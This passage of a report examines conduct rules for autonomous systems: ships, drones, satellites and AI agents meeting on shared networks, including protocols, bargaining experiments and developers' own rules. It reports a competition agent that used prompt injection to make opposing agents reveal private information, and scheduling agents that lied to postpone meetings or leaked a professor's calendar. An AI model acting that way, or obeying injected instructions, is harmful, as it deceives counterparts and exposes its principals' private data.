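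The draft code keeps a human master, who may be ashore, responsible for every autonomous ship. It relies on the existing collision regulations for avoiding other ships and has no separate procedure for encounters between two ships without crews. That is a reasonable start for merchant ships, which usually want to keep out of each other's way. It would not help with the patrol boats, because the code is for cargo ships and excludes navies.

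In February 2026 governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on responsible military use of AI. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, but the United States and China did not. The declaration concerns matters within each military, such as human responsibility, testing and training, so a state could follow all of it without any agreement on how its drones should behave towards other states' drones.

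A UN expert group on autonomous weapons ended its final scheduled session in Geneva in September 2026. The text it worked on through that session is about the laws of war. It covers human judgment and control over the use of force, and weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. These questions are more serious than which machine gives way, but they arise when a weapon selects a target, and most encounters between patrolling machines involve no attack.

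American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later their defence ministers announced that they would set up channels to defuse incidents, and their naval officers met in Hawaii under the 1998 consultative agreement to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. Those naval meetings would be a natural place to discuss Shugart's small amendments. Neither the nuclear statement nor the announcement includes a rule for uncrewed craft.

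### Satellites without a right of way

Satellite operators have even fewer agreed rules to build on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to show due regard for each other's interests, but in 1997 the US Navy noted that there were no rules for which spacecraft has the right of way. States have not adopted a general right-of-way rule since. This gap also complicates compensation, because liability for a collision between two satellites depends on fault, which is hard to establish when neither operator had a clear duty to move.

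On 2 September 2019 the European Space Agency fired the thrusters of its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. The two operators had exchanged emails several days earlier, when the estimated risk of collision was about 1 in 50,000, and agreed that neither needed to act. The estimate then rose to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the level at which the agency normally manoeuvres. A fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its staff from seeing the later messages, so the agency acted alone and raised Aeolus by about 350 metres.

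The agency's decision was safe only because Starlink 44 stayed on its course. If SpaceX had seen the new estimate and also decided to act without a reply, both satellites might have climbed. Two people who meet in a corridor can block each other in the same way, though in orbit staying put is the easy choice because moving uses fuel.

In March 2021 NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites, which can plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres automatically, would move out of the way while NASA's spacecraft hold their course, so that the two do not dodge into each other. If a Starlink satellite cannot manoeuvre, SpaceX informs NASA, which can then plan a manoeuvre of its own. The rule assigns the manoeuvre by ownership, which both operators can establish without measuring anything, and gives the work to the operator that can do it most easily. Because the rule applies by default, a lost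 email no longer leaves both sides unsure who will act, unless that email was SpaceX's notice that a satellite cannot manoeuvre.

The agreement does not help other operators. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites. In the second case, according to China, the satellite kept manoeuvring according to an unknown strategy, so the station's controllers could not predict its position. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision. A Starlink satellite that reliably gives way to NASA may look erratic to an operator without such an agreement.

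Cooperation has improved in places. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's space agency had contacted NASA for the first time about a possible collision between their satellites and suggested that NASA hold still while China moved. For that one encounter, the message had the same effect as NASA's agreement with SpaceX. Two months later, SpaceX said that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch, whose operator had not shared its planned path, had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite.

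Operators will not be able to settle every case by message for much longer. Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or nearly 800 a day. Many of these were to avoid debris, which cannot give way, so no rule of priority was needed. But active satellites are multiplying faster than agreements between pairs of operators. Fifty operators would need 1,225 agreements to cover every pair, while a single right-of-way rule would cover them all. NASA and SpaceX could keep their own arrangement on top of that rule.

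## Conduct rules for software agents on shared networks

Agreements between pairs of operators are even less practical for software agents than for satellites. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other, had more than 770,000 registered agents in early 2026, as Ruan reports in *Governance by Design* (2026). Only about 90,000 were active, but even those could form four billion pairs. Developers have therefore written common protocols that any agent can use. Agents with no prior contact can now exchange messages easily, but the protocols barely cover how they should treat each other.

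### What the protocols cover

Suppose the hotel chain from the earlier chair example needs another 400 chairs. Its buying agent can use A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google released in April 2025, to look up a furniture seller's Agent Card. The card is a small file that lists what the seller's agent can do and where to reach it. The buying agent then sends its order as a task, and the seller's agent reports on the task until it is finished. The seller's agent may check the stock using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 to connect agents to tools and data.

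Other protocols help an agent establish whom it is dealing with. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent an identifier that it can prove is its own without a central registry. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public records of agents' identities, feedback about them and checks by independent validators. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) describes a fifth protocol, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), as built around negotiation, in which one agent makes a proposal and another accepts, rejects or counters it.

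Suppose a second hotel chain orders the same 400 chairs before the first has confirmed. Even if every message arrives correctly, none of these protocols determines how long the seller must hold the chairs for the first buyer, whether the second may outbid it, or whether a person should approve the sale. A2A lets an agent pause a task and report that it needs more input, and MCP lets a tool's server ask the user a question, but developers still have to decide when to use these features. Blycha and colleagues find a similar gap in the frameworks companies use to run several agents together, where any built-in legal controls depend on the implementation.

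### Five protocols and six functions

Kang and Diponegoro compared the five protocols as they stood in June 2026. They listed six functions that a group of agents needs to govern itself, drawing on political theory, parliamentary procedure, research on shared resources and agent societies, and regulations such as the EU's AI Act. They read each specification and classified each function as supported, partial or absent. A function counted only if the specification itself defined it, since developers can build almost anything on top of a messaging system. They gave two points for full support and one for partial support, so the maximum score was 12.

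| | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Preserved dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 1 |
| **A2A** | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| **ACP** | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| **ANP** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
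| **ERC-8004** | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | 2 |

None of the five protocols fully supports any of the six functions, and all five lack voting, preserved dissent and human escalation. Kang and Diponegoro did not count MCP's questions to users as escalation, because the specification does not define when a decision must go to a person, such as when confidence is low or risk is high. They think A2A could fill the gaps most easily, since developers can add extensions to it, though none of its four official example extensions concerned governance.

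Some of the scores are debatable. Kang and Diponegoro treat ANP as a way of routing messages, but its design also includes a layer in which agents negotiate how they will communicate. ACP received a "partial" for deliberation, and by the same standard ANP probably should too. IBM's team agreed in August 2025 to merge ACP into A2A, so new agents are unlikely to use ACP, the protocol with the best provision for negotiation.

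Ruan reaches a similar result using the sociologist Talcott Parsons' theory of what every society needs. He checked for 64 institutional functions in the network of agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and found at most 19% of them. The protocols had the same pattern of gaps, with plenty of technical infrastructure but very little for settling values or collective goals.

### Why a committee's rules do not suit strangers

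Kang and Diponegoro's main example uses rules that would be sensible for a committee. A company wants five agents to decide together whether a system design meets its compliance requirements. A moderator admits a security reviewer as the designated sceptic, the agents challenge each other's claims and cast sealed votes, and the reviewer's objection stays on the record. If the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6, the decision goes to a vice-president.

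Two robots that meet in a corridor can't settle who should reverse by voting, because each would presumably vote for the other, and two voters who disagree always tie. They have no group to join and no minority whose view needs preserving. Kang and Diponegoro gave ACP only partial credit for negotiation because bargaining between two parties with opposing interests is not a community reasoning together. But negotiation is useful to strangers, and for a hotel chain and a furniture seller, bargaining is the kind of deliberation that matters.

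Audit and human escalation suit brief encounters better. A reliable record helps two companies settle a dispute afterwards, and some decisions should go to a person. But with two principals, the agents need to establish which principal's person decides and what each agent does while waiting. A protocol could score 12 out of 12 without answering those questions or specifying which agent yields and when the exchange ends.

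### Infrastructure outside the agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond messaging to "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, as opposed to driver training. Its nine proposals include tools for tracing an agent's actions to someone, shaping its interactions and dealing with harm.

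In the chair example, identity binding would link the buying agent to the hotel chain, so the seller would know who had to pay. An escrow account could hold the money until the chairs arrived. A rollback mechanism could cancel the order if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other. The seller could also open a separate channel for agents, with its own rules, and close it during an attack while human customers kept shopping.

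These tools have drawbacks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that owners may supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes are easy to undo, and no rollback can undo an injury caused by a robot. Infrastructure is also hard to replace once everyone depends on it. The protocol that directs traffic between internet networks lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out such a claim and took the site down worldwide. A version that allows these claims to be verified has since spread only slowly.

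Chan and colleagues describe their proposals as a platform for policies and norms, which others would have to supply. The proposals depend on those norms, just as a traffic light depends on drivers having learned that red means stop.

### A harness for dealing with other people's agents

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to writing actual rules. They first tested how agents manage without such rules. Agents for a fictional professor and for one to seven students or teaching assistants had to arrange half-hour meetings, and each agent had access only to its own principal's calendar. Every agent ran on GPT-5.4 in one set-up, while in the other, one agent (usually the professor's) ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers ran each version ten times.

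Using private messages, the GPT-5.4 agents sent more than a hundred messages to arrange one meeting between one student and the professor. Most were unnecessary, because the agents kept exchanging pleasantries and acknowledgements after the booking. When the professor had to gather all the assistants for one meeting, the mixed group failed in every run with more than one assistant, because the professor's agent handled each conversation separately and could not combine the answers. Giving each agent a single memory for all its conversations raised the success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%.

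A group chat sharply reduced the number of messages, but one agent would change a proposal while another was still writing a reply to it. In larger groups, the mixed set-up tended to succeed less often with the group chat than with private messages and a shared memory.

Outcomes were worse when agents were dishonest. A dishonest agent that replied promptly with excuses could often get the staff meeting postponed, because nobody had specified a quorum or who could postpone it. When students' agents each asked about a different weekday, the professor's agent named the events on the professor's calendar in every run, so anyone who combined the answers could learn where the professor would be all week.

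Chugh and colleagues propose a *social harness*, software around each agent that manages its dealings with other people's agents. Its two lowest layers verify identities and deliver messages in a reliable order. Above them, a "personal firewall" checks messages before the agent sends or acts on them. The next layer contains the conduct rules, which consist of shared norms and what Chugh and colleagues call *contracts*, formal protocols each written for one kind of task. At the top, shared institutions investigate misconduct.

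A contract for meetings might require that an agent answer each proposal with an acceptance or a counter-proposal, and that all messages stop once the meeting is booked. It might also specify that five of seven assistants are enough, and that only the professor may postpone. Because the contract is formal, a computer can check in advance whether agents that follow it will always finish, even if one of them stalls. The firewall can then reject messages that break the contract.

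Chugh and colleagues did not test agents equipped with the harness, so the experiments support the diagnosis more than the remedy. The researchers do not settle who should write the contracts, and they expect the firewall's checks to slow every message. A contract also helps only if both agents have it, which is easier to arrange within one university than between two strangers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, focuses less on how agents should behave when they meet. The foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the memo grew out of a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution. According to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, 40 experts attended. The memo calls for standard agent IDs, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability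 and insurance. None of these determines which agent yields, but the tests would help by showing where agents most need a rule.

### Rules set by the host

All these proposals try to add order to an open network. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a network is not a society if its agents interact through improvised channels, without common norms or a way to resolve disputes. In their view, agents become a society only when a platform or system sets the terms of their interaction, for example by requiring disclosure or penalising manipulation.

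This is partly a dispute about the word "society". Lee and colleagues also consider two or three agents negotiating prices too few to be a society, so by their definition no set of rules could make the two robots in the corridor into one. The robots still need a rule. But Lee and colleagues are right that having a host helps. Like the building with a code on its corridor doors, a host can make its rules common knowledge by having every agent accept them on entry.

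The oldest host rule for software visitors is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Martijn Koster, a Dutch engineer, proposed it in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. The standard includes a closure rule, under which a visitor may fetch any page that the file does not mention. It also has a precedence rule, under which the longer and therefore more specific entry prevails when two conflict. If a shop closes its "/chairs" section but opens "/chairs/prices", the visitor may read the prices. If the file does not exist, the visitor may fetch everything, but if the server cannot deliver the file because of an error, the visitor must stay out of the whole site.

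A robots.txt file cannot stop a visitor, and the standard warns that its rules are not a form of access control. A visitor can also give a false name. The file covers fetching pages, not placing orders or dealing with other agents. People also disagree about whether it applies to agents at all, because it was meant for crawlers that collect pages in bulk. According to Google's documentation, its tools generally ignore the file when a user has asked for a particular page.

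Website owners can set stricter rules in their terms of use and sue to enforce them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser had an agent that could shop on Amazon for users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon wanted such agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision not to admit them. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user.

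Platform terms can also govern how agents treat each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts or platform terms define acceptable behaviour, so that companies can design their agents to comply and arbitrators have a standard to apply. For valuable deals, it also recommends naming arbitrators and allowing a cancellation period, though these measures work only at human speed.

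Small hosts can write rules too. The organiser of a dinner-party chatroom in 2026 set a time limit and rules about disclosure. A similar time limit would have ended the scheduling agents' exchange of pleasantries, and a disclosure rule could have required the professor's agent to offer free times without naming the events in between.

However, a host's rules may favour the host. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a business that relies on advertising and prefers protocols in which agents cannot easily block other agents' advertisements. Many encounters also have no host, or have one who never considered agents.

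### Rules chosen on meeting

Agents without a host can agree on a protocol when they meet. Samuele Marro and colleagues designed Agora for this purpose in 2024. Two agents begin in ordinary language, which any language model can handle but is slow and expensive. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they write a structured format for it. Each then produces a short program to process those messages without running its language model. The agents identify the format by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its text, so each can check that the other has the same version. In a demonstration with 100 agents, Agora cost about a fifth as much as using ordinary language throughout.

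ANP's negotiation layer works similarly. One agent proposes a protocol, and the other accepts it, rejects it or suggests changes. Once they agree, both generate code for it and can test the code before using it.

Both systems mainly settle the form of messages, but agents could use the same procedure to choose rules of conduct, and it matters that they write the result down. In *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, Chopra contrasts formal protocols, which he calls hard guardrails, with natural-language instructions, which are ambiguous and provide only soft guardrails.

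Consider a constructed example. Two coding agents want to change the same function in an open-source mapping library. Agent A works for a taxi company and wants to rename the function, while Agent B works for a hospital and wants to add a feature to it. Whichever change goes in second will need reworking. The project's maintainers require every change to pass the tests, and require every agent to follow a short set of rules called "basic conduct", but have no rule on competing changes. The agents could proceed as follows:

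1. **Identity.** Each agent sends a signed message that names its principal, and checks the other's signature.
2. **Authority.** A may agree to an order of changes and delay its own by up to a day. B may also agree to an order, but must ask a person at the hospital before accepting a delay of more than two hours.
3. **Comparison.** Each sends a signed list of the rule sets it supports, with a hash of each text. A supports "basic conduct", "shared files" and "release week". B supports "basic conduct", "shared files" and "medical software".
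4. **Choice.** They have two sets in common. "Shared files" is more specific, because it covers only agents that are changing the same file, so they choose it. If neither common set were more specific, they would take the one whose hash came first in numerical order.
5. **Confirmation.** Each posts the hash of "shared files" on the project's public discussion page. The rules take effect when both posts are there.
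6. **Conduct.** Under "shared files", the change with the lower request number goes first. The project's server numbered A's request 812 and B's 815, so A goes first. A needs 90 minutes, which B may accept without asking anyone.

The agents would fall back on "basic conduct" if they had no other rule set in common, or if one failed to confirm within ten minutes. Neither would overwrite the other's work or do anything it could not undo, and both would let the maintainers decide the order. Agents would use this fallback regularly. If each agent had an even chance of supporting each of five optional rule sets, two agents meeting for the first time would have none in common 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

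The public page in step 5 makes the choice nearly common knowledge. With private messages, A could not be sure that its last message had arrived, B could not be sure that its acknowledgement had arrived, and so on.

Web browsers make a similar choice when they open an encrypted connection. The browser lists the versions of the encryption protocol it supports, and the website picks one. In 2014 security researchers showed that an attacker could disrupt the first connection attempts until the browser fell back on an obsolete version with a serious flaw. Signed lists and a strict fallback make such attacks harder for outsiders, but they do not stop a participant from hiding a rule set it supports. If B expected the maintainers to favour a hospital, it might leave "shared files" off its list. The maintainers could discourage this by taking a day or more over every such decision, so that both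 agents would usually do better to agree.

### When structure gets in the way

The exchange above takes six steps to settle one question, and more structure does not always help. In 2026, Harvard Business Review described a simulation in which companies' AI agents looked for business with each other. Infobae also published the article in Spanish. The researchers varied how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed, how much the agents could decide on their own, whether the agents could see signs of each other's reputation, and how rigidly a protocol structured their conversations.

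Of the four measures, only disclosure helped consistently. More autonomy helped mostly when agents had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it, and visible reputations mainly helped agents get each other's attention. The structured protocol reduced progress towards deals in the early and middle stages. In the article's interpretation, rules meant to discipline the interaction suppressed it.

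The article does not name the models, describe the protocol's steps or give the number of runs and the size of the effects, so the result is hard to apply elsewhere. Less progress is not necessarily worse, since a good protocol might end hopeless talks sooner. The finding on disclosure also needs qualifying. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) points out that disclosure between agents changes what each demands, so it can help them find a worthwhile trade and also make them fight harder over the gains. A single decision-maker, by contrast, can't lose by having more information, because it can always ignore it.

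The simulation seems to conflict with the scheduling experiments, in which Chugh and colleagues found that agents did badly for lack of structure. The tasks may explain the difference. Companies exploring a possible deal don't yet know what they want to discuss, so a rigid sequence of messages may prevent a useful question. The scheduling agents knew what they had to decide but lacked rules on who should speak and when to stop. In the coding example, the "shared files" rule fixes only the order of the two changes. The agents can still discuss everything else, including whether B's feature could go in under the new name.

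## Rules one side adopts alone

The two coding agents could settle on "shared files" because both took part in choosing it. Often, though, the other side will not answer, or the agents will meet before anyone has offered them a set of rules. A principal can still adopt a *unilateral rule*, a rule of conduct that one side adopts, and may announce, without the other's agreement. A delivery company that puts "our robots keep to the right" on its website has adopted one. This is the quickest way to fill a gap because nobody has to negotiate, but how well the rule works depends on how the other side responds.

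### "I will drive on the right"

Horowitz and Scharre made the case in the CNAS report that proposed an autonomous incidents agreement. Without an agreement, they suggested, a country could simply declare how its autonomous systems will behave. They compared this to a driver who announces "I will drive on the right side of the road" and advises everyone else to do the same. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

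1. Both sides want to avoid a crash more than they want any particular way of avoiding it.
2. The other side hears the announcement and believes it.
3. Given that belief, the other side does best to fit in with the announced behaviour.
4. Once the other side fits in, the announcing side does best to keep its word.

If all four hold, both sides end up on the right without having agreed to anything. Suppose the lobby outside the service corridor is wide enough for two robots. Passing smoothly earns each company 1 point, and a collision loses each of them 10. Before any announcement, the parcel robot can't predict which side the lunch robot will take. If the caterer announces that its robots keep right, the parcel robot should keep right too as soon as it considers the announcement more likely true than false. The caterer has no reason to lie, since a false announcement would lead to collisions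 that wreck its own robots.

The parcel company can also check the caterer's announcement each time their agents meet in the lobby. Horowitz and Scharre point out that outsiders cannot inspect the software of another country's autonomous system but can watch what it does. After a hundred smooth passes, the parcel company hardly needs the announcement on the website, at least until the caterer updates its software.

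A unilateral rule can be useful even if the other side ignores it, because a crew is safer when it can predict one of two craft than when it can predict neither. This supports the judgement in Shugart's exercise that the United States should follow his rules for drones whatever China does.

### When both sides want to go first

The first premise fails in the corridor, where only one robot fits and each company wants its own to go first. A selfish announcement can work there even if the listener mostly doubts it, whereas a generous one has to be almost fully believed. With the payoffs used earlier, if the caterer announced "our robots never reverse", the parcel robot would wait if it were just over 15% sure that this was true. If the caterer announced "our robots always reverse", the parcel robot would have to be about 85% sure before it drove ahead.

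Both companies can work this out, so both are tempted to announce that their robots never reverse. If both do, the robots will wait and jam the corridor if each company believes the other, or collide if neither does. The company that announces first has an advantage, because the other does better to accept 1 point per meeting than to risk losing 10. Announcements can still coordinate two sides whose interests conflict, but the conflict encourages each side to announce first and to make its announcement hard to take back.

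A listener may also doubt a statement because the speaker would want it believed even if it were false. The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed checking for this in 1990. A driver who intends to keep left does not want others to think she will keep right, so they have reason to believe what she announces. A furniture seller's agent that announces "$40 a chair is our lowest price" wants the buyer to believe it whether or not the seller would accept $30. The buyer therefore learns little from the announcement, however clearly the seller words it.

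The last premise fails when following the announced rule puts a side at too great a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Under the older rules for capturing merchant ships, a submarine had to surface, where it was easy to attack. States had tried to regulate submarines before the war, but the advantage of breaking the rules was too great, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Anyone relying on a rival's announcement therefore has to consider how much following the rule would disadvantage the rival in a crisis, when the disadvantage is likely to be greatest.

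### Shooting second

Horowitz and Scharre apply the idea to weapons. A country could declare that its autonomous ships and aircraft will fire back if fired upon, and combine this with a "shoot-second posture", meaning that they never fire first. If every country did the same, none would have a reason to start shooting, and the situation could be stable.

Uncrewed craft suit this posture better than crewed ones, because losing one to the first shot costs money instead of lives. But the shared interest in holding fire weakens if a surprise attack could destroy most of a drone fleet at once. Few drones would then be left to fire back, so a government that expected a war would be tempted to strike first.

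The rule also requires a machine to recognise an attack. The Russian fighters over the Black Sea never fired at the American drone. A shoot-second drone would need instructions on whether dumped fuel, a laser in its camera or a jammed radio link counts as fire. A broad definition would risk the drone shooting in response to a harmless manoeuvre, but a narrow one would stop it from defending itself against any attack the definition left out.

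Errors can also start a fight between drones that fire only when attacked. Suppose drones from two countries meet 1,000 times a year, and each drone mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 meetings. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 18%. The mistaken drone fires, and the other drone, now really under attack, returns fire. Each has followed its rule, based on its own sensor readings. Requiring two independent signs of an attack would make this much rarer, but some drones would be lost while waiting for the second sign.

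Observation helps less here than in the lobby, where each meeting shows which side a robot keeps to. A drone that has never been under fire has not shown whether it will fire back, so its threat to do so has to be credible without a demonstration, and some threats are not. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that anyone would believe a state that claimed its machines would start a war in response to some act and that its leaders could not stop them. The more disastrous the promised response, the more reason the leaders have to keep a way of cancelling it.

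### What developers tell their own agents

AI developers already write unilateral rules for how their models treat other agents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should act on, from everyone else. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that is not a principal as information. If a seller's agent tells a hotel chain's agent "you must confirm within five minutes", the hotel's agent learns that the seller is in a hurry but has no duty to obey.

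Anthropic wants Claude to be courteous to other agents as long as they are courteous in return, and allows it to treat them with suspicion once they prove hostile. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent its interests. Anthropic suggests judging a message between agents by whether the human principals would approve of it if they fully understood it.

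The late-2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses a similar issue by ranking sources of instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Text from web pages, files and other software has no authority by default, and a message from another company's agent will usually arrive as such text.

These rules prevent one agent from taking orders from another, which is important for security, but they do not determine which of two agents yields. If two coding agents each treat the other's request to wait as information rather than an order, they still have not settled which one waits. "Considerate" is also an open-ended standard, like good seamanship, so two developers may train their models to interpret it differently.

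The documents are also of limited use for predicting how another agent will behave. Anyone can read them, but a seller's agent often cannot tell which model the buyer's agent runs on or what the buyer has added to its instructions, so it cannot be sure that a published rule applies to that agent.

### Negotiating norms

In autumn 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was working on what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. According to NDTV Profit, the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment, and the details come from unnamed people close to the company.

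Several questions remain open, including when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation and how far it should distrust the other agent without, as the French technology site Clubic reports, becoming paranoid. An agent would be easy to cheat if it believed every claim, but it would miss good deals and waste time on checks if it believed none.

Anthropic has also considered having the user sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to the mandate in French law, under which a representative may act only within the powers it has received. With such a document, the chair seller could check that the hotel chain's agent is allowed to buy 400 chairs.

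If the document showed that the buyer's agent may pay up to $35 a chair, the seller would have little reason to accept less. If it showed a ceiling of $32 that only a person could raise, the buyer's limit would be more believable than if the agent merely stated it. But the seller's agent could arrive with a signed floor of $34, and then the two agents couldn't make a deal unless a person changed one of the limits. The safest version for both sides would probably confirm the agent's authority to buy and leave out the price.

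Anthropic's researchers have also compared agents with human professionals, according to Realtid's Swedish report *AI ska förhandla din lön*. They note that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

One reason not to leave all this to developers is that a unilateral rule from a developer with a large market share is close to being a general rule, and the other parties have no say in it. Clubic notes that in July France's competition authority passed on companies' fears that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude. The authority also called for open standards so that no dominant company could dictate the rules of the market.

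### What consideration costs

Whether companies will adopt considerate rules depends partly on how much their agents lose by following them. Three large bargaining experiments give some idea of the size of that loss.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents trade personal belongings on their behalf in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend, and no one could intervene once trading began. The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the small Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four runs, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

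The stronger model, Opus, had a clear advantage over Haiku. Comparing items that sold at least twice across the four runs, the researchers estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Instructions mattered much less. Some people asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to start with very low offers. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and after accounting for that the difference was not statistically significant. Buyers with aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less. On this evidence, a friendly style costs little. However, participants chose their own instructions, so friendly and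 aggressive people may have differed in other ways, and the market may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

The people represented by the weaker model did not notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus, the stronger model, 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. It is therefore more important for the stronger side to adopt a rule of treating the other side considerately, since the owner of a weaker agent will not object to a bad deal that looks fair.

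Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more directly. In six offices, 201 employees each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to try to get everyone a book they would like. Anthropic later re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

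Clubic, which gives the fullest figures, reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. But being ruthless raised an agent's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12. A company worried about its results would gain far more from buying a stronger model than from dropping its considerate instructions.

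The score is imprecise because it used Claude's estimate of what each person wanted. When Anthropic compared pairs of books, that estimate matched the person's own ranking 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the loss to real readers could have been larger or smaller than 0.02. The stakes were also low, since a bad trade meant an unwanted book.

Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, studied a much larger set of bargains through a competition at MIT. Entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which held more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as job contracts and leases. Realtid reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. The published study also found that dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. An agent can be warm and still hold out for a good price, so these results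 support a considerate manner more than they support giving way.

One of the most effective agents used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information. An agent can safely thank an opponent like that, but if it trusts the opponent, it may reveal the most its user would pay. It is also hard to separate the effect of warmth from the skill of the entrants who chose to include it, because they wrote whole sets of instructions.

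All three experiments suggest that an agent loses little on average by being courteous. They provide less evidence about how an agent fares if it always concedes, and about how opponents behave when they know it will.

### The agent that always gives way

If a company's robots always yield, other companies can program theirs never to yield. In the corridor, a parcel robot that always reversed would earn less than if the robots took turns, though still much more than without a rule. Its shortfall compared with taking turns could grow, because the caterer would no longer have a reason to avoid the parcel robot or schedule deliveries around it.

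The effect is worse in heavy traffic. Suppose a robot needs 90 seconds to get through a narrow stretch of pavement and gives way to every oncoming robot. If those robots arrive at random, one a minute on average, it waits about two minutes for a long enough gap. If three arrive every minute, it waits about 28 minutes. A robot that waits that long is harmless but useless, and its owner will sooner or later make it more assertive, as Waymo did with its cars at stop signs. Always yielding also fails when every robot does it, as happened with the two robots in Balashikha.

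One reply is for the robot to yield once, letting one oncoming robot through and then taking its turn, as drivers do when two lanes merge. On the busy pavement, this would reduce the wait to the time one robot takes to pass. But the others have to know the rule. If a company's robots have yielded for years, everyone expects them to, and the first ones to insist on a turn may cause the collisions that the old rule prevented. If the rule is to yield once to each company, another company can also exploit it by registering its robots under new names.

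Another reply is to reciprocate. In computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the most successful strategy was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It rewards cooperation and discourages repeated exploitation. However, if one player mistakes a cooperative move for a hostile one, two players using the strategy can take turns retaliating for a long time. Forgiving an occasional hostile move prevents this, but it also lets some genuine hostility go unpunished.

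Retaliating in a corridor also risks a large loss. A robot that refuses to reverse to punish the other gains 1 point if it wins the turn, but if the two collide, it ends up 11 points worse off than if it had yielded. It would be safer for the companies to retaliate elsewhere, for example by charging for lost time. Reciprocity also requires an agent to remember whom it has dealt with. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that current agents work well when they can treat each other like tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

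A more cautious reply is to pause and ask a human. This suits decisions that are expensive or impossible to undo, and a person may notice a trick that the agent missed. But the pause is a concession if delay favours the other side. Another buyer may take the chairs while the hotel chain's agent waits for a manager. A seller that knows about the rule can also set short deadlines. Staff time is limited too. An agent that handles 300 negotiations a day and refers one in ten to a person, at five minutes each, takes up two and a half hours of staff time.

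A company can limit these drawbacks by combining the replies. Its robots could yield once when a delay would do little harm, reciprocate with companies they meet often, and call a person only when much is at stake. Outsiders would find this combination harder to predict than "always yield", so announcing it would be less useful.

### Training agents to resist exploitation

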